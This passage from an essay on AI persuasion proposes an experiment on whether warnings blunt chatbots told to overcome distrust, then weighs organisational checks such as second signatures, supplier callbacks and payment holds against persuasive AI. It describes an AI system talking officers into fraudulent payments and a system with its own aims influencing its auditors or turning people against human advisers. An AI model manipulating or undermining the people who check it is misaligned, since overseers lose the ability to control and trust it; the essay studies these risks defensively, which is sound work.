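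More importantly, these experiments gave the AI little chance to target people's skepticism. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't tell their chatbot which notice a person had seen, so it couldn't adjust its approach from the start. They also instructed it to argue for a policy rather than to win the person's trust.

A better experiment would use three models already shown to differ widely in persuasive effect. Researchers would randomly assign each person to one model and to either a standard warning or none. In half the conversations, the chatbot's instructions would be only to argue for the policy. In the rest, the instructions would also say whether the person had seen the warning and direct the chatbot to overcome any distrust. A neutral conversation would provide a baseline.

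If suspicion reduces persuasion by a fixed proportion, the warning should remove the same percentage of every model's effect. If it removes a fixed number of points, that percentage should shrink as models become more persuasive. If chatbots can talk people out of their suspicion, the warning should do less against chatbots told to overcome distrust than against others, and that difference should be greatest for the most persuasive model. Letting people leave at any time without losing pay would show whether the warning also makes them more likely to end the conversation.

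Such an experiment is feasible. If opinions varied as much as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data, about 1,200 people per group would usually be enough to distinguish a warning that removes half of a 12.6-point effect from one that removes a quarter. Twelve groups plus the neutral one would require roughly 15,600 people, far fewer than in the 2025 study. Researchers should also repeat the conversations over several weeks, since people may lose their suspicion slowly.

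The main obstacle may be safety, because a record of which replies best overcame distrust would help anyone building a manipulative system. The UK AI Security Institute already keeps most transcripts from the debater experiments private, partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models. Researchers could publish the size of the effects and keep the conversations private.

### Skepticism built into rules

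Organizations don't have to rely on one person's suspicion. A company can require a second signature on large payments, and a laboratory can require two people to approve copying sensitive files. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the AI, so that it can't overcome them just by improving its own design.

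Requiring a second signature protects less as AI systems become more persuasive, because the second person can be persuaded too. Suppose a system can talk 20% of finance officers into approving a fraudulent payment. If two officers have to approve it and the system must persuade each separately, it succeeds 4% of the time. A system that can persuade 50% of officers succeeds 25% of the time, and one that can persuade 90% succeeds 81% of the time. The second signature prevents four fifths of the frauds that the weakest system would get past a single officer, but only a tenth of those that the strongest would.

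This calculation also assumes that the officers judge independently. If the second one signs 80% of what the first approved, the weakest system succeeds 16% of the time instead of 4%. The same problem arises if both officers ask the same assistant for advice. To be independent, the second officer would need to examine the evidence herself, without hearing the first officer's reasons or using the system that supplied them.

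Some checks don't depend on anyone's resistance to argument. An officer can call the supplier on a number from an old contract, or the bank's software can hold every large transfer for two days. Even a very persuasive argument for the payment doesn't change what the supplier says on the phone, and the delay gives people time to think of objections.

But people can change these rules. After two hundred correct recommendations, a phone call to confirm the next one may look like a waste of time, and a manager may drop the requirement without anyone having argued for it. A system with aims of its own could also influence the people who are supposed to check it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this risk for auditors, and the reply about AI advisers raises the possibility of an AI getting people to distrust or dismiss particular human advisers. Requiring independent approval for rule changes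 would help, though someone has to maintain that requirement too.

Rules like these also apply only to decisions that an organization controls, and nobody countersigns Joan's vote. She could make her own rule, such as asking someone from the other campaign for their twenty facts before she decides, but nobody else would enforce it.
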